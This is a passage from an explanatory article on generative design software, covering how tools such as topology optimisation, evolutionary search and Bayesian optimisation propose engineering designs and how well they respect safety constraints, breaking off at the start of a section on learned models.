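# Generative design tools and the safety of letting algorithms propose designs

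## What is a generative design tool, and how does it differ from a passive one?

A generative design tool is software that produces candidate designs from goals and limits that a person states. Engineers use such tools for brackets, vehicle frames and aircraft parts, and architects use them for floor plans and the outlines of buildings. Most other design software is passive, meaning it records, draws or analyses what a person has already decided. The distinction matters for safety because many of these parts carry people, and a generative tool may produce a part whose shape no person chose.

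An engineer who uses ordinary CAD (computer-aided design) to design a bracket that holds a load off a wall comes up with every shape the software analyzes. The engineer draws a plate with two bolt holes and an arm, then runs a finite element analysis, which divides the part into small elements and computes its stresses and deflections. If the stress near the wall is too high, the engineer thickens the arm and runs the analysis again, stopping when the result is good enough or time runs out.

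The second time, the engineer does not draw the arm. In Fusion, Autodesk's CAD program, the engineer models only the "preserve" regions, which must stay, such as the metal around the bolt holes, and the "obstacle" regions, which must remain empty, such as the path of a screwdriver. *Seamless Generative Design to Manufacturing*, Szymeczek's class handout for the software, explains that loads and supports attach only to preserve regions. The engineer then enters candidate materials, an objective such as the greatest stiffness, a safety factor (the load a part can bear divided by the load it is expected to bear) and a manufacturing method. For 3D printing, the engineer also enters a minimum thickness and the steepest overhang the printer can print. According to McGarry's *Topology Optimization and Autodesk Fusion* (2025), the software can return dozens or even hundreds of options, with the weight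 and safety of each.

In 2018, General Motors and Autodesk used this second process to redesign a seat bracket, the part to which a car's seat belts fasten. According to Autodesk, the engineers specified the connection points, strength and mass, and the software produced more than 150 valid designs. The engineers chose one that was 40 percent lighter and 20 percent stronger than the original and replaced eight components with a single 3D-printed part. These are a vendor's figures for a proof of concept, and Autodesk reports no crash test of the bracket.

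### Conti's contrast

Maurice Conti, who then worked for Autodesk, popularized the distinction in a 2016 talk that TED later released, *The incredible inventions of intuitive AI*. He said that human tools have been "completely passive" for three and a half million years. A chisel carves only where the artist points it, and even advanced software does nothing without explicit direction. A generative tool needs only "your goals and your constraints". In his example, a designer working on a drone chassis tells the computer that the drone has four propellers, should be as light as possible and must be aerodynamically efficient. The computer then produces designs that people on their own "never could've imagined".

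He overstated two things. First, he said the computer explores "the entire solution space", meaning every possibility that meets the criteria. No computer does this. If we divide the drone's volume into a coarse grid, ten cells each way, and each cell is either solid or empty, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible layouts. That is roughly a 1 with 301 zeros after it, while the observable universe holds about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The software looks at a tiny, carefully steered sample.

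In the bracket study, the engineer drew the bolt holes and the forbidden regions and decided what would count as a good bracket, but nobody drew the metal in between. That is a more modest statement than Conti's claim that "no one ever drew anything", though it still describes a large change in who decides what.

### The problem in symbols

Nearly all of these tools work on some version of one mathematical problem:

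*minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0*

The *x* stands for the design variables, the quantities the software may change. It can be a single number, such as the thickness of the bracket's arm, or a list of a million entries that say where there is metal and where there is none. The objective, *f*, is the quantity the search tries to minimize, here the mass. (Maximizing a quantity is the same as minimizing its negative.) The constraints are the conditions every acceptable design must meet. Those in *g* are limits, written as quantities that must be zero or less, such as the stress minus the permitted stress. Those in *h* must hold exactly. For example, the bracket's bolt holes must line up with holes in the wall that are 60 millimetres apart, so the distance between the bolt holes minus 60 millimetres must be zero.

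Suppose the arm is an aluminium plate 100 mm long and 40 mm wide that must hold 500 newtons at its tip, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. The engineer can change only its thickness, *t* millimetres. The arm's mass is then 10.8*t* grams and, by standard beam theory, its greatest bending stress is 7,500/*t*² megapascals. If the alloy yields at 250 megapascals and the engineer wants a safety factor of 2, the stress may not exceed 125 megapascals, so *g(t)* = 7,500/*t*² − 125. The thinnest arm that meets this limit is about 7.75 mm thick and weighs 84 grams.

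The design space is the set of all designs that the variables can describe, which here means every possible thickness. A design is feasible if it meets all the constraints, and in this example the feasible designs start at 7.75 mm. The evaluator is whatever scores a candidate. Here it is two short formulas, but for a real bracket it would be a simulation, a learned model or a physical test.

An evaluator normally works in only one direction, taking a design and returning its performance. Hatchuel, Le Masson and colleagues (2021), in *What is Generative in Generative Design Tools?*, treat it as typical for generative algorithms that nobody can compute the design from the wanted performance in a reasonable time. School algebra can work back from the performance to a single thickness, but not to a million cells, so the software has to propose a design, score it and propose another.

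Objectives also conflict. In an example from Autodesk's *About Design Criteria for a Study*, a developer may want the largest floor area to rent out and the smallest outer surface to pay for. The bracket should be both light and stiff. At 7.75 mm, its tip sags by 1.5 mm under the load. At 10 mm, it sags by 0.7 mm and the arm weighs 108 grams. At 12 mm, it sags by 0.4 mm and the arm weighs 130 grams. None of these three arms is both lighter and stiffer than another. An arm of some other shape that weighed 120 grams and sagged by 0.8 mm would be heavier and sag more than the 10 mm plate, so there'd be no reason to build it. The designs that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another form the Pareto front. Software can find the front, but it can't choose which of those designs to build unless somebody decides how many grams a millimetre of sag is worth.

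### Where the line falls

Writers on design do not agree on what "generative" means. Caetano, Santos and Leitão (2020), in *Computational design in architecture*, found that their colleagues used some of the field's terms ambiguously and inconsistently. *Generative Design by Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats a definition from Singh and Gu that covers any digital model used to explore designs, which would include a spreadsheet. *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design* (2021) uses a narrower definition, in which algorithms "directly synthesize designs", whether by explicit programming or by learning from examples.

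It is easier to classify a tool by asking who decides what the design variables are, who produces the candidates by giving those variables values, and who selects among the candidates. The table gives the answers for the two brackets and for five awkward cases.

| Tool | Fixes the variables | Produces candidates | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing in ordinary CAD | Person | Person | Person |
| Parametric CAD model | Person | Person, by typing values | Person |
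| Geometric constraint solver | Person | Software, usually one | Person accepts or redraws |
| Shape grammar | Author of the rules | Whoever or whatever applies the rules | Person |
| Optimiser for one thickness | Person | Software | Software, by the objective |
| Chatbot that writes one CAD program | Mostly the language model | Language model | Person accepts or rejects |
| Generative study of a bracket | Person and software maker | Software | Software ranks, person picks |

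The middle question determines whether a tool is generative. A tool is generative when the software uses stated goals and limits to set the design variables to values that no person chose. The other two questions show how much more control has moved from people to the software.

Parametric CAD links dimensions by formulas, so that moving the bolt holes apart also widens the plate. The software recomputes the drawing only after a person enters a number, so the tool is passive. *Deep Generative Design* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2019) cites the distinction that parametric design varies the geometry directly, while generative design varies the definition of the problem. This fits a study in which the engineer changes the loads and gets a new shape for each, but it doesn't fit every case. Krish's 2011 definition, which *Generative Design by Reinforcement Learning* also quotes, describes generative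 design as a process that runs on top of parametric CAD and explores its parameters. A passive file becomes the design space of a generative tool when it is attached to a loop that picks the numbers and scores the results. Whether a tool is generative therefore depends on how the model, loop and person are arranged, not on the file itself.

A geometric constraint solver is the part of a CAD program that keeps two lines parallel or a circle tangent to an edge. It solves *h(x)* = 0 and has no *f*. It produces coordinates that nobody typed, but a fully constrained sketch leaves almost no freedom in choosing them, and in a loose sketch the solver usually settles near what the user drew. Calling it generative would make the term apply to nearly all CAD.

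Shape grammars are harder to classify. A shape grammar is a set of rules for replacing one shape with another. Stiny and Mitchell wrote one that restates part of Palladio's architectural rules and generates ground plans for villas. It is generative in the ordinary sense, since it produces plans that Palladio never drew, but it has no objective and so no way to rank them. A shape grammar becomes a full generative design tool once somebody adds a way to score its designs.

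The optimiser that finds 7.75 mm for the arm, by contrast, passes the test because it has an objective, a constraint and a search, and returns a value no one typed, even though the engineer drew everything else about the part. *Generative Design of Physical Objects using Modular Framework* (2022) would exclude it because it treats generative design as starting with no prior object. Hatchuel and colleagues would also exclude it, because they hold that an algorithm is generative only if it builds a structured set of designs that people can compare, such as a Pareto front, rather than a single artefact. That requirement is reasonable if the aim is to help designers explore, but it is too strict for safety purposes, because one strange bracket that nobody drew needs as much checking as any of 150.

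The chatbot would not meet that demand either. When asked for a bracket, a language model writes one short program that builds one part, with no search or evaluator unless someone adds them. But it determines details that the Fusion study leaves to the engineer, such as whether the bracket has a rib and how many bolts hold it. It therefore takes over more of the design than the optimiser does, with less testing. The gap between the two is already closing. *Neural Concept launches MCP to help AI agents operate commercial CAD tools* (Dotson, 2026) reports on a product that lets AI agents (language models that call software and revise their work in a loop) run the CAD programs engineers already use.

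In most generative systems, a designer still has to specify the procedure that makes the designs, and with it the design space. According to Autodesk's *Geometry Systems for AEC Generative Design Codify Design Intents Into the Machine*, no overall theory tells people how to craft a good one. *DeepCloud. The Application of a Data-driven, Generative Model in Design* (2019) proposes that a system could learn both the design space and how to explore it from earlier designs, without the designer's supervision. In such a system, no one would have written down what the software may change.

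The difference between passive and generative tools is therefore a matter of degree. A value someone chose does differ from a value no one chose, but a tool can set one such value or a million. If it sets only a single thickness, the engineer can verify it by hand so easily that the difference hardly matters. As the tool sets more values, the part of the design that the engineer could not have predicted from the inputs grows.

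### Origins

The idea is much older than the products. In the 1960s the German researcher Ingo Rechenberg developed evolution strategies, which change designs at random, keep the best and repeat. *Mapping Generative Design*, by Csuros and Schneider, includes a picture of one of the experiments, a jointed plate in a wind tunnel. George Stiny and James Gips introduced shape grammars in the 1970s, and by the 1990s architects such as John Frazer were evolving building forms under the name "evolutionary architecture". Parametric CAD arrived at the end of the 1980s and gave such methods a geometry they could vary.

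Autodesk turned the idea into a mass-market product. Autodesk Research's *Project Dreamcatcher* set out to build a CAD system that could generate thousands of options that all met the designer's goals. Architosh's *Unveiled Autodesk Generative Design brings power of machine intelligence to manufacturing* (2017) names Airbus and Under Armour among its early customers. Autodesk released the technology as a standalone program, Autodesk Generative Design, and by 2018 also offered it inside Fusion. In September 2026, the company previewed new AI agents across its three industry product lines (Autodesk, 2026).

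### What the person still controls

An engineer who draws a bracket controls it line by line and learns a good deal about it along the way. When a generative tool supplies 150 finished brackets instead, the engineer controls the result only by specifying what the tool should produce, choosing among the options, and checking the design before anyone builds it.

The specification is easy to get wrong. If the software can change the aluminium arm's width as well as its thickness, with the same load and stress limit, the formulas give a thin blade standing on edge. At 40 mm deep and 1.5 mm wide, the blade weighs 16 grams, a fifth of the original, and exactly meets the stress limit. By the usual textbook formula, however, it would buckle sideways at under 400 newtons, less than the 500 it must carry. The software can still propose it because nobody wrote a constraint against buckling. An engineer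 working by hand would hardly have drawn such a blade, and so never needed that constraint. Conti's remark that passive tools do "exactly what we tell them and nothing more" also fairly describes this generative one.

A check is only worth having if it uses something the search did not, because running the same stress formula on the blade again would give the same pass. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) warns that a large set of generated designs may also make it harder for designers to pick the best. Conti looked forward to a shift "from craving obedience from our things to valuing autonomy". Before that shift extends to a part that anchors a seat belt, somebody has to show that a specification, a check and a choice can together catch what the engineer used to catch while drawing.

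## How does the software search a space too large to list?

A beam on a grid of 60 by 20 cells, each solid or empty, has 2<sup>1200</sup> possible layouts, or about 10<sup>361</sup>. As with the drone's grid, no computer could test them all. Fixing the amount of metal hardly helps, because about 4 × 10<sup>359</sup> layouts remain even if exactly half the cells must be solid. This is a small problem by the field's standards. *A 99 line topology optimization code written in Matlab* (Sigmund, 2001) uses a grid of this size as the default example in a program for students, and engineers now run the same kind of search on grids with millions of cells.

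The software tests from a few dozen to a hundred thousand designs, using the results so far to pick the next one. The methods differ mostly in how much information they get from each test. Some calculate the effect of changing each cell in the grid from a single simulation. Others get only one score per simulation, so they need far more simulations.

### Topology optimisation of a cantilever

A cantilever is a beam held at one end and loaded at the other, like the arm of the bracket. In Sigmund's version the grid has 32 by 20 cells, a wall holds the left edge, a force of one unit pulls down on the lower right corner, and metal may fill 40 percent of the area. Topology optimisation works out which cells should hold the metal.

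The objective is compliance, which is the force multiplied by the distance the loaded point moves. The 7.75 mm arm sagged by 1.5 mm under 500 newtons, so its compliance was 0.75 joules. Low compliance means a stiff part. In symbols, the problem is:

*minimise c(ρ) = F<sup>T</sup>U subject to V(ρ) ≤ 0.4V<sub>0</sub>, K(ρ)U = F and 0 ≤ ρ<sub>e</sub> ≤ 1*

Here *F* lists the forces, *U* lists how far each corner of the grid moves, and *K* is the stiffness matrix that connects them. *V* is the volume of metal and *V*<sub>0</sub> is the volume of the whole grid. The design variables are the cell densities *ρ*<sub>e</sub>, each of which can take any value from 0 (empty) to 1 (solid).

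Allowing in-between values looks like a mistake, since no workshop stocks half-dense aluminium. The reason is that an on-off switch has no slope. A density can rise by a thousandth, and the software can calculate what that does to the compliance. To steer the result back towards real metal, most programs use a rule called SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalization). Andreassen, Clausen and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient topology optimization in MATLAB using 88 lines of code*, write it as:

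*E(ρ) = E<sub>min</sub> + ρ<sup>p</sup>(E<sub>0</sub> − E<sub>min</sub>)*

*E* is the stiffness of the material in a cell, *E*<sub>0</sub> that of solid metal, and *E*<sub>min</sub> a tiny value that keeps the equations solvable when a cell is empty. The power *p* is usually 3, which *PyTopo3D* (2025) still gives as the common choice for three-dimensional parts. A half-dense cell then has about an eighth of the stiffness of a solid one, so two half-dense cells use as much metal as one solid cell but provide a quarter of the stiffness. The search is allowed to use half-dense cells, but this penalty makes it drift towards solid and empty ones.

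The program starts with every cell at a density of 0.4 and runs a finite element analysis. From the result it computes each cell's sensitivity, meaning how much the compliance would change if that cell became slightly denser:

*∂c/∂ρ<sub>e</sub> = −pρ<sub>e</sub><sup>p−1</sup>(E<sub>0</sub> − E<sub>min</sub>)u<sub>e</sub><sup>T</sup>k<sub>0</sub>u<sub>e</sub>*

The last three factors measure how much the load deforms the cell, where *u*<sub>e</sub> holds the movements of its corners and *k*<sub>0</sub> is the stiffness matrix of a standard cell. The minus sign means that extra metal never makes the part more flexible. One analysis yields all 640 sensitivities, whereas changing each cell slightly in turn would take 641 analyses. For most objectives other than compliance, the program has to solve one more system of equations per round (the adjoint method), which still takes very little computation.

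Next the program moves metal from cells that barely deform to cells that deform a lot. It divides the size of each cell's sensitivity by a number *λ*, the Lagrange multiplier, and multiplies the cell's density by the square root of the result. If the new layout uses too much metal, the program raises *λ*, which lowers the densities. If it uses too little, the program lowers *λ*. Each try halves the range of possible values for *λ*, and the program repeats this until the total is right. It also limits how much any density can change in one round.

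For example, four cells might each have a density of 0.4, with sensitivities of size 9, 4, 1 and 1. No density can change by more than 0.2, and the total must stay at 1.6. The Lagrange multiplier that keeps the total fixed is 2.56, and the new densities are 0.6, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Without the limit on changes, the first cell would have reached 0.75. Under the SIMP rule, the first cell is now about 14 times as stiff as the last. After a few more rounds, the load runs through a handful of nearly solid bars.

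### Filtering and stopping

Without correction, this procedure produces checkerboards, in which solid and empty cells alternate and touch only at their corners. Mirzendehdel and Suresh (2026) explain in *STORX* that the simulation overestimates the stiffness of this pattern when it uses simple square elements. Checkerboards therefore score well even though they would be useless as parts.

A filter that averages each cell with its neighbours prevents checkerboards. Each cell's weight is the filter radius minus its distance from the cell being averaged. With the radius of 1.2 cells that Sigmund used for the cantilever, a cell's own density counts for 60 percent of the average and each of its four direct neighbours for 10 percent. If we apply such a filter to the densities of a checkerboard, the solid cells drop to 0.6 and the empty ones rise to 0.4. The pattern then loses its advantage, because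 the SIMP rule gives such intermediate densities very little stiffness for the material they use.

The filter also sets a minimum width for the bars. Without it, finer grids would produce ever finer bars. Andreassen and colleagues ran one beam on three grids, from 60 by 20 cells up to 300 by 100, and with a filter of fixed physical size they got the same arrangement of bars each time. The filter blurs the edges somewhat. The choice of filter also affects the score. On the coarsest grid, the same beam with the same amount of metal had a compliance of 217 when they filtered the sensitivities and 234 when they filtered the densities.

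Sigmund's program stops when no density has changed by more than 0.01 since the previous round, a criterion he calls "rather 'sloppy'". Some grey cells usually remain, and the simplest fix is to make every cell above some cutoff solid and every other cell empty. In *On the usefulness of non-gradient approaches in topology optimization* (Sigmund, 2011), optimizing a cantilever of 24 by 12 cells took 60 analyses. Applying the cutoff then lowered its compliance from 76.88 to 64.18, because the grey cells had been an inefficient use of metal. *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization* (Ferrari and Sigmund, 2020) builds the cutoff into the search as a smooth step that the program can sharpen as it runs.

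Gradient searches of this sort typically need 50 to 1,000 analyses, largely regardless of the number of cells. They can search a space of 10<sup>361</sup> layouts because at each step they calculate which way to adjust each of the 1,200 cells to improve the design.

### Switching cells on and off

Some engineers prefer to avoid half-dense metal. Evolutionary structural optimization (ESO), which involves no breeding despite its name, starts with a full block, deletes the cells with the lowest sensitivities, analyzes what remains and repeats. It cannot restore a cell it deleted too early. On the 32 by 20 grid, removing 2.5 percent of the original block per round deletes 16 cells each time and leaves 40 percent of the block after 24 rounds.

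BESO, the bidirectional version, can restore cells. *An efficient evolutionary structural optimization method for multi-resolution designs* (2019) describes the cycle. The program averages each cell's sensitivity with its value from the previous round to stop cells from flickering on and off. It sets a slightly smaller target volume, then empties cells with sensitivities below one threshold and fills those with sensitivities above another. An empty cell has almost no strain, so its ranking comes from the filter, which spreads its neighbours' values into it. A gap beside a heavily loaded bar therefore tends to fill up.

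BESO gives crisp shapes, but its calculations are more approximate. A sensitivity estimates the effect of a tiny change in a cell's density, while BESO makes the largest change possible by switching the cell between solid and empty. *Finite Variation Sensitivity Analysis for Discrete Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures* (2021) notes that the ideal would be to switch each cell and recompute the objective, which is the computation that sensitivities are meant to avoid.

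Mirzendehdel and Suresh ran both methods on an L-shaped bracket, a standard test because stress collects at the inner corner. With the load at the middle of the edge, BESO's bracket did slightly better on the stated objective, with a compliance of 21.2 joules against 21.7 for SIMP's. But its computed peak stress was 490 megapascals, against 23 for SIMP's. The exact ratio means little, because a grid of square cells measures peak stress poorly and its jagged edges exaggerate it. Still, the problem included no goal or limit for stress, so an engineer who looked only at compliance would have picked the bracket with the far higher computed stress.

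### Evolutionary search

Computing sensitivities requires a simulation whose equations the programmer can differentiate. Many commercial simulators return only a score, and some choices, such as the number of bolts, have no slope. Evolutionary search needs only scores. It keeps a population of designs, selects the better ones, produces new designs by mixing them (crossover) and altering them at random (mutation), and repeats.

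In this example of one generation, the aluminium arm must again hold 500 newtons with a stress of at most 125 megapascals. The software can now change both width and thickness, but the arm must be at least 20 mm wide and at most 15 mm thick, which rules out the thin upright blade. Each design's score is its mass in grams plus a penalty of one gram for every megapascal above the stress limit, and lower scores are better.

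| Arm | Width × thickness | Mass | Stress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 × 10 mm | 108 g | 75 MPa | 108 |
| B | 30 × 10 mm | 81 g | 100 MPa | 81 |
| C | 40 × 7 mm | 76 g | 153 MPa | 104 |
| D | 50 × 9 mm | 122 g | 74 MPa | 122 |
| E, a mutation of B | 26 × 10 mm | 70 g | 115 MPa | 70 |
| F, a cross of B and C | 30 × 7 mm | 57 g | 204 MPa | 136 |

The first four arms are the old population. B and C score best and become parents. E is a copy of B with its width randomly reduced, and F takes its width from B and its thickness from C. The software keeps the best four of the six, which are E, B, C and A, and the best score falls from 81 to 70. It keeps C even though C breaks the stress limit. This can help because the lightest arms that meet the limit lie right at it, and the search can approach them from either side.

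The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the penalty were a tenth of a gram per megapascal, F would score 65 and rank first in the population, even though its safety factor is 1.2 and the engineer asked for 2.

Someone also has to decide when to stop the search. *Prediction and optimization of mechanical properties of composites using convolutional neural networks* (2019) ends its genetic search when the score stops changing much or the search reaches its limit on generations. It also describes a tradeoff in every such search. Refining the current best design too much leads to a local optimum, while exploring too widely takes an enormous number of tests.

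Sigmund thinks engineers should rarely use these methods for topology. His 2011 article examines a published evolutionary search on the 24 by 12 cantilever. With the top and bottom halves forced to mirror each other, the search reached a compliance of 64.25 after 15,730 analyses, while his gradient program reached 64.18 after 60. Without the symmetry requirement, the evolutionary search did worse, ending at 65.79 after 19,800 analyses. The larger space contains every symmetric design, so the search had certainly missed the best one. Sigmund adds that even without formulas for the slopes, an engineer could estimate them by slightly changing each of the 288 cells in turn, and 60 rounds of that would take only 17,340 analyses.

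Christiansen and Sigmund (2020), in *Compact 200 line MATLAB code for inverse design in photonics*, found a similar gap when designing a flat lens with 1,000 variables. The genetic algorithm took 27,600 evaluations, while the gradient method took 208 and produced a lens that was about 18 percent better. Christiansen and Sigmund ran the genetic algorithm on its standard settings and concede that tuning would improve it. But a gap of this size is not unusual. *Gradient-free neural topology optimization* (2024) reports that gradient-free searches take on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 evaluations and gradient searches on the order of 10 to 100.

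This is strong evidence about grids with hundreds of cells or more and smooth objectives, but weaker evidence about other problems. *A differentiable structural analysis framework for high-performance design optimization* (2024) compared methods on a smaller task, reducing the volume of a structure. Both gradient-free methods cut the volume faster at first, by breaking constraints. The genetic algorithm then reached a feasible design close to the gradient method's in similar time, but its geometry was unlike any of the others. *Evolutionary black box topology optimization challenges and promises* accepts that the approach needs more computation and defends it for problems where gradients are hard or impossible to get. Sigmund himself allows for exceptions, such as mechanisms that snap between two positions.

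Engineers often combine the two approaches. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, used BESO to lay out the members of a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. They then set the members' dimensions with particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves through the design space, each pulled towards the best point it has found and the best the group has found. A method that needs only scores suits this step because there are far fewer dimensions than cells and the wind and wave simulator supplies only results.

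### Keeping more than one design

An evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, so it can return a whole Pareto front in one run. NSGA-II, the best-known method for this, ranks designs by whether others beat them on every objective.

Suppose five arms compete for three places, and both mass and sag should be low. Their masses and sags are 84 grams and 1.5 mm, 108 grams and 0.7 mm, 110 grams and 0.67 mm, 120 grams and 0.8 mm, and 130 grams and 0.4 mm. NSGA-II first eliminates the 120-gram arm, because the 108-gram arm is both lighter and stiffer. None of the remaining four is better than another on both measures, so the algorithm selects among them by spacing. It always keeps the two ends of the front, here the lightest arm and the stiffest. The other two are similar, and it drops the 110-gram arm because that arm's neighbours are closer together. Mutation and crossover then produce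 new designs from the three remaining arms, which are spread out along the front.

A Pareto front can still consist of 50 versions of the same idea. Quality-diversity search tries to return good designs of different kinds, and its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, does this with a grid of boxes. The engineer picks features that distinguish one kind of design from another, and each box holds only the best design found so far with that combination. For a bracket, the features might be height and number of ribs, with mass as the score:

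| | No ribs | One rib | Two ribs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 108 g | 90 g | 95 g |
| Tall | 101 g | empty | 88 g |

In one update, the software picks an occupant at random, say the flat bracket with one rib, and alters it. The new bracket is tall, has one rib, meets the stress limit and weighs 112 grams. It is heavier than everything in the archive, so an ordinary genetic algorithm would probably discard it, but MAP-Elites keeps it because its box was empty. If the next change produces a flat bracket with two ribs, the software replaces the 95-gram occupant of that box if the new bracket weighs 92 grams, but discards the new bracket if it weighs 97.

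Odd designs kept in this way sometimes lead to excellent ones several changes later. The engineer also gets a choice between real alternatives, which matters if some quality that nobody wrote down, such as ease of inspection, makes the tall bracket the better choice. The weakness is that the archive is diverse only in the features someone picks, and they can pick only two or three, because ten features with ten levels each would make ten billion boxes.

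### Bayesian optimisation

Evolutionary searches often need thousands of tests, which take too long to run when each one is a slow simulation. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, lists how long one test takes with a full simulation and with a surrogate, a fast approximate model that can replace it.

| Design | Full simulation | Surrogate |
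|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional airfoil | 0.5 CPU-seconds | 0.0012 CPU-seconds |
| Passenger car | 90 CPU-hours | 0.02 CPU-hours |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | 1.13 GPU-hours | 1.2 CPU-seconds |
| Delta wing | 450 CPU-hours | 0.1 GPU-seconds |

Testing 1,000 delta wings by full simulation would take a single processor core 51 years, but with the surrogate it would take under two minutes. For the airfoil, 1,000 full simulations take less than nine minutes, so a surrogate is mostly a convenience.

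Bayesian optimisation builds its surrogate during the search. It starts with a few simulations and fits a model, usually a Gaussian process, that gives a prediction for every untested design and a measure of its uncertainty. Then it chooses one design to simulate, adds the result to its data and fits the model again.

The software chooses which design to simulate next by considering both the surrogate's prediction and its uncertainty. Suppose a team wants the rear-window angle that minimizes a car's drag, and the best drag coefficient so far is 0.260. For one angle, close to those already tested, the surrogate predicts 0.259 with an uncertainty of 0.002. For another, in a gap between tests, it predicts 0.265 with an uncertainty of 0.015. The first is unlikely to beat 0.260 by much, while the second could reach 0.250 or lower. A common rule, expected improvement, averages the possible gains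 and counts every loss as zero, because the team can always keep its current best. It gives 0.0014 for the first angle and 0.0038 for the second, so the software simulates the second. If the result is 0.252, the team has a new best. If it is 0.275, the test fills the gap and the software stops searching there.

This method suits problems with perhaps a few dozen variables and very slow tests, but not a grid of 1,200 cells, where a few hundred simulations leave nearly everything uncertain.

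The surrogates in ShapeBench, by contrast, are trained beforehand and stay fixed while an optimiser searches. *EngiBench* (Felten, Apaza and colleagues, 2025) describes how genetic algorithms, gradient methods and Bayesian optimisation can all run on such a model. The searches must save at least as much computing time as the training uses. Fazliani and colleagues trained their model of the combat aircraft on 3,570 full simulations at 1.13 GPU-hours each, or about 4,000 GPU-hours before any search began. That makes more sense for a benchmark that many optimisers will use than for a single aircraft. Because the surrogate is fixed, any error in its prediction for the chosen design also goes undetected unless someone runs the full simulation at the end.

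The best of these optimisers varies so much from one ShapeBench task to the next that success on one task is almost useless for predicting success on another.

### How constraints enter

For safety, how a method handles limits matters more than how quickly it lowers the objective. There are four common ways to impose a limit.

| Method | Example | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the variables | Cells that must stay empty | Every candidate obeys | Covers only limits that someone can express as geometry |
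| Hard rejection | Discard any arm above 125 MPa | Every accepted design passed the test | Wasted tests, perhaps no design at all |
| Penalty | One gram per excess megapascal | None | Someone has to guess the weight |
| Multiplier | The price *λ* on metal | The limit holds once the search has converged | Usually needs slopes, and early designs may break the limit |

Building a limit into the variables is the safest option where possible. Sigmund keeps a round hole open for a pipe by resetting those cells to the minimum density in every iteration, and Fusion's obstacle regions keep space clear for a screwdriver. Christiansen and Sigmund needed a lens that a factory could make by extruding a flat pattern, so they gave all the cells in each column a single shared variable, which kept every candidate uniform from top to bottom. The lens focused less light than the unrestricted one, because a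 smaller design space usually reduces performance. A stress limit can't be built in this way, because nobody knows the stress until the simulation has run.

Rejecting designs that break a limit is simple, and it doesn't hide failure. Mirzendehdel and Suresh ran a random search over four dimensions of a cantilever with a hole, and 10 of the 22 samples met the limit on area. With hundreds of variables and several limits, the share of samples that pass can fall so low that the search returns nothing, and some runs in ShapeBench ended without a feasible design. Checking the quickest limits first saves time. EngiBench, for example, lets users test a design for broken constraints before simulating it.

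Yu and colleagues' system stopped exploring only when a foundation scored at least 85 out of 100 overall and at least 60 on each of five measures, including cost and fatigue life. An average alone would have let a low cost make up for a short fatigue life. The minimum of 60 limits this trade-off but still allows some of it, so the system also checked strength and fatigue against fixed limits.

Penalties are popular because they work with any method and turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. But they also turn a requirement into a preference, so a design that breaks the limit can win if it saves enough mass, as arm F showed. A very heavy penalty mostly prevents this, but it discards designs like C that help the search approach the limit. NSGA-II's usual rule avoids having to guess the size of the penalty. It ranks every feasible design above every infeasible one, and ranks infeasible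 designs by violation, smallest first.

The program adjusts a multiplier automatically, so nobody has to guess its value. In the four-cell example, it found the value at which the design used exactly the permitted amount of metal. That value also shows how much stiffness a little more metal would add. When limits are harder to compute than volume, the search may break them for many rounds before it settles. Mirzendehdel and Suresh's gradient search on the cantilever with a hole began with an area of 1.906 square metres, above the limit of 1.8, and ended at 1.7995.

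Steps after the search can undo any of this. Applying a threshold to the grey cells changes the part, and Sigmund warns that this works only when there is at most one simple constraint. He could choose a cutoff that gave the right volume, but if there had also been a stress limit, there might have been no single cutoff that satisfied both.

### Why the result is good but rarely the best

A gradient search stops where no small change improves the design. If the objective has a single valley, that point is the best design overall. The arm with one variable has a single valley, as does the cantilever with *p* = 1, where half-dense metal has half the stiffness. Raising *p* to 3 removes the grey metal but creates many valleys, and the search ends in whichever one it enters. Felten and colleagues give the same warning about the gradient optimisers in EngiBench.

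Engineers reduce the problem by raising *p* slowly, so that the search begins in the single valley and the others form around it. Sigmund did this on a cantilever of 400 by 200 cells and also used a much smaller filter. After 779 rounds, he had a structure with many fine bars. It was 3 percent stiffer than the simple structure his standard settings had found in 42 rounds, and it closely resembled the best layout known from theory. Most parts have no such theoretical layout to compare with.

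Methods that search more widely don't guarantee the best design either. For the cantilever with a hole, Mirzendehdel and Suresh tried a single gradient run, two methods that start gradient runs from many places, and random sampling. The single run found the stiffest design, at 3.95 joules, after 1,070 analyses. The many-start methods reached 4.00 and 4.02 joules. Random sampling also reached 4.02, within 2 percent of the best result, after only 22 analyses, which shows how easy a problem with four variables can be. On their solid cantilever with half the metal, SIMP gave 6.98 joules, ESO 6.48, BESO 6.43 and a method that moves the part's boundaries 6.31. Leftover grey cells may account for some of SIMP's higher figure. Each of these four programs stopped and reported an optimised beam, but at most one can have found the best design.

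To prove that a design is the best, the software would have to rule out all the others. Mathematical bounds can eliminate whole families of designs at once, which works for small problems with on-off variables, but for large grids the bounds are usually too loose to rule out every alternative. They can still limit how much better another design could be. Without a filter, the cantilever at *p* = 1 is at least as stiff as any solid-and-empty layout on the same grid with the same amount of metal, so if a finished design comes within 5 percent of that stiffness, no other such layout could improve on it by more than that margin.

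## How do learned models and AI agents produce designs, and do they respect the constraints?

Topology optimisation and evolutionary search both propose a design, score it and propose another. Inverse design tries to skip this loop. An engineer trains a model on past designs and their performance, then enters the properties a new part should have, and the model produces a shape. For an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing), the input might be a cruising speed and a lift coefficient, and the output is the outline, which Felten and colleagues describe with 192 points in EngiBench. They say the output is rarely the best design, so engineers often use it as the starting point for an ordinary optimiser.

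The loop also enforced the constraints. In every round, the topology optimisation program recomputed the volume of metal and brought it back to the limit. A trained model has no such step unless somebody adds one. It learns from examples that met the constraints, but its own designs may not meet them.

### How a model learns shapes

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a design. The discriminator receives a design and estimates the probability that it came from the training set and not from the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds better, and adjusts the generator so that its designs get higher estimates. In theory, the best possible discriminator gives:

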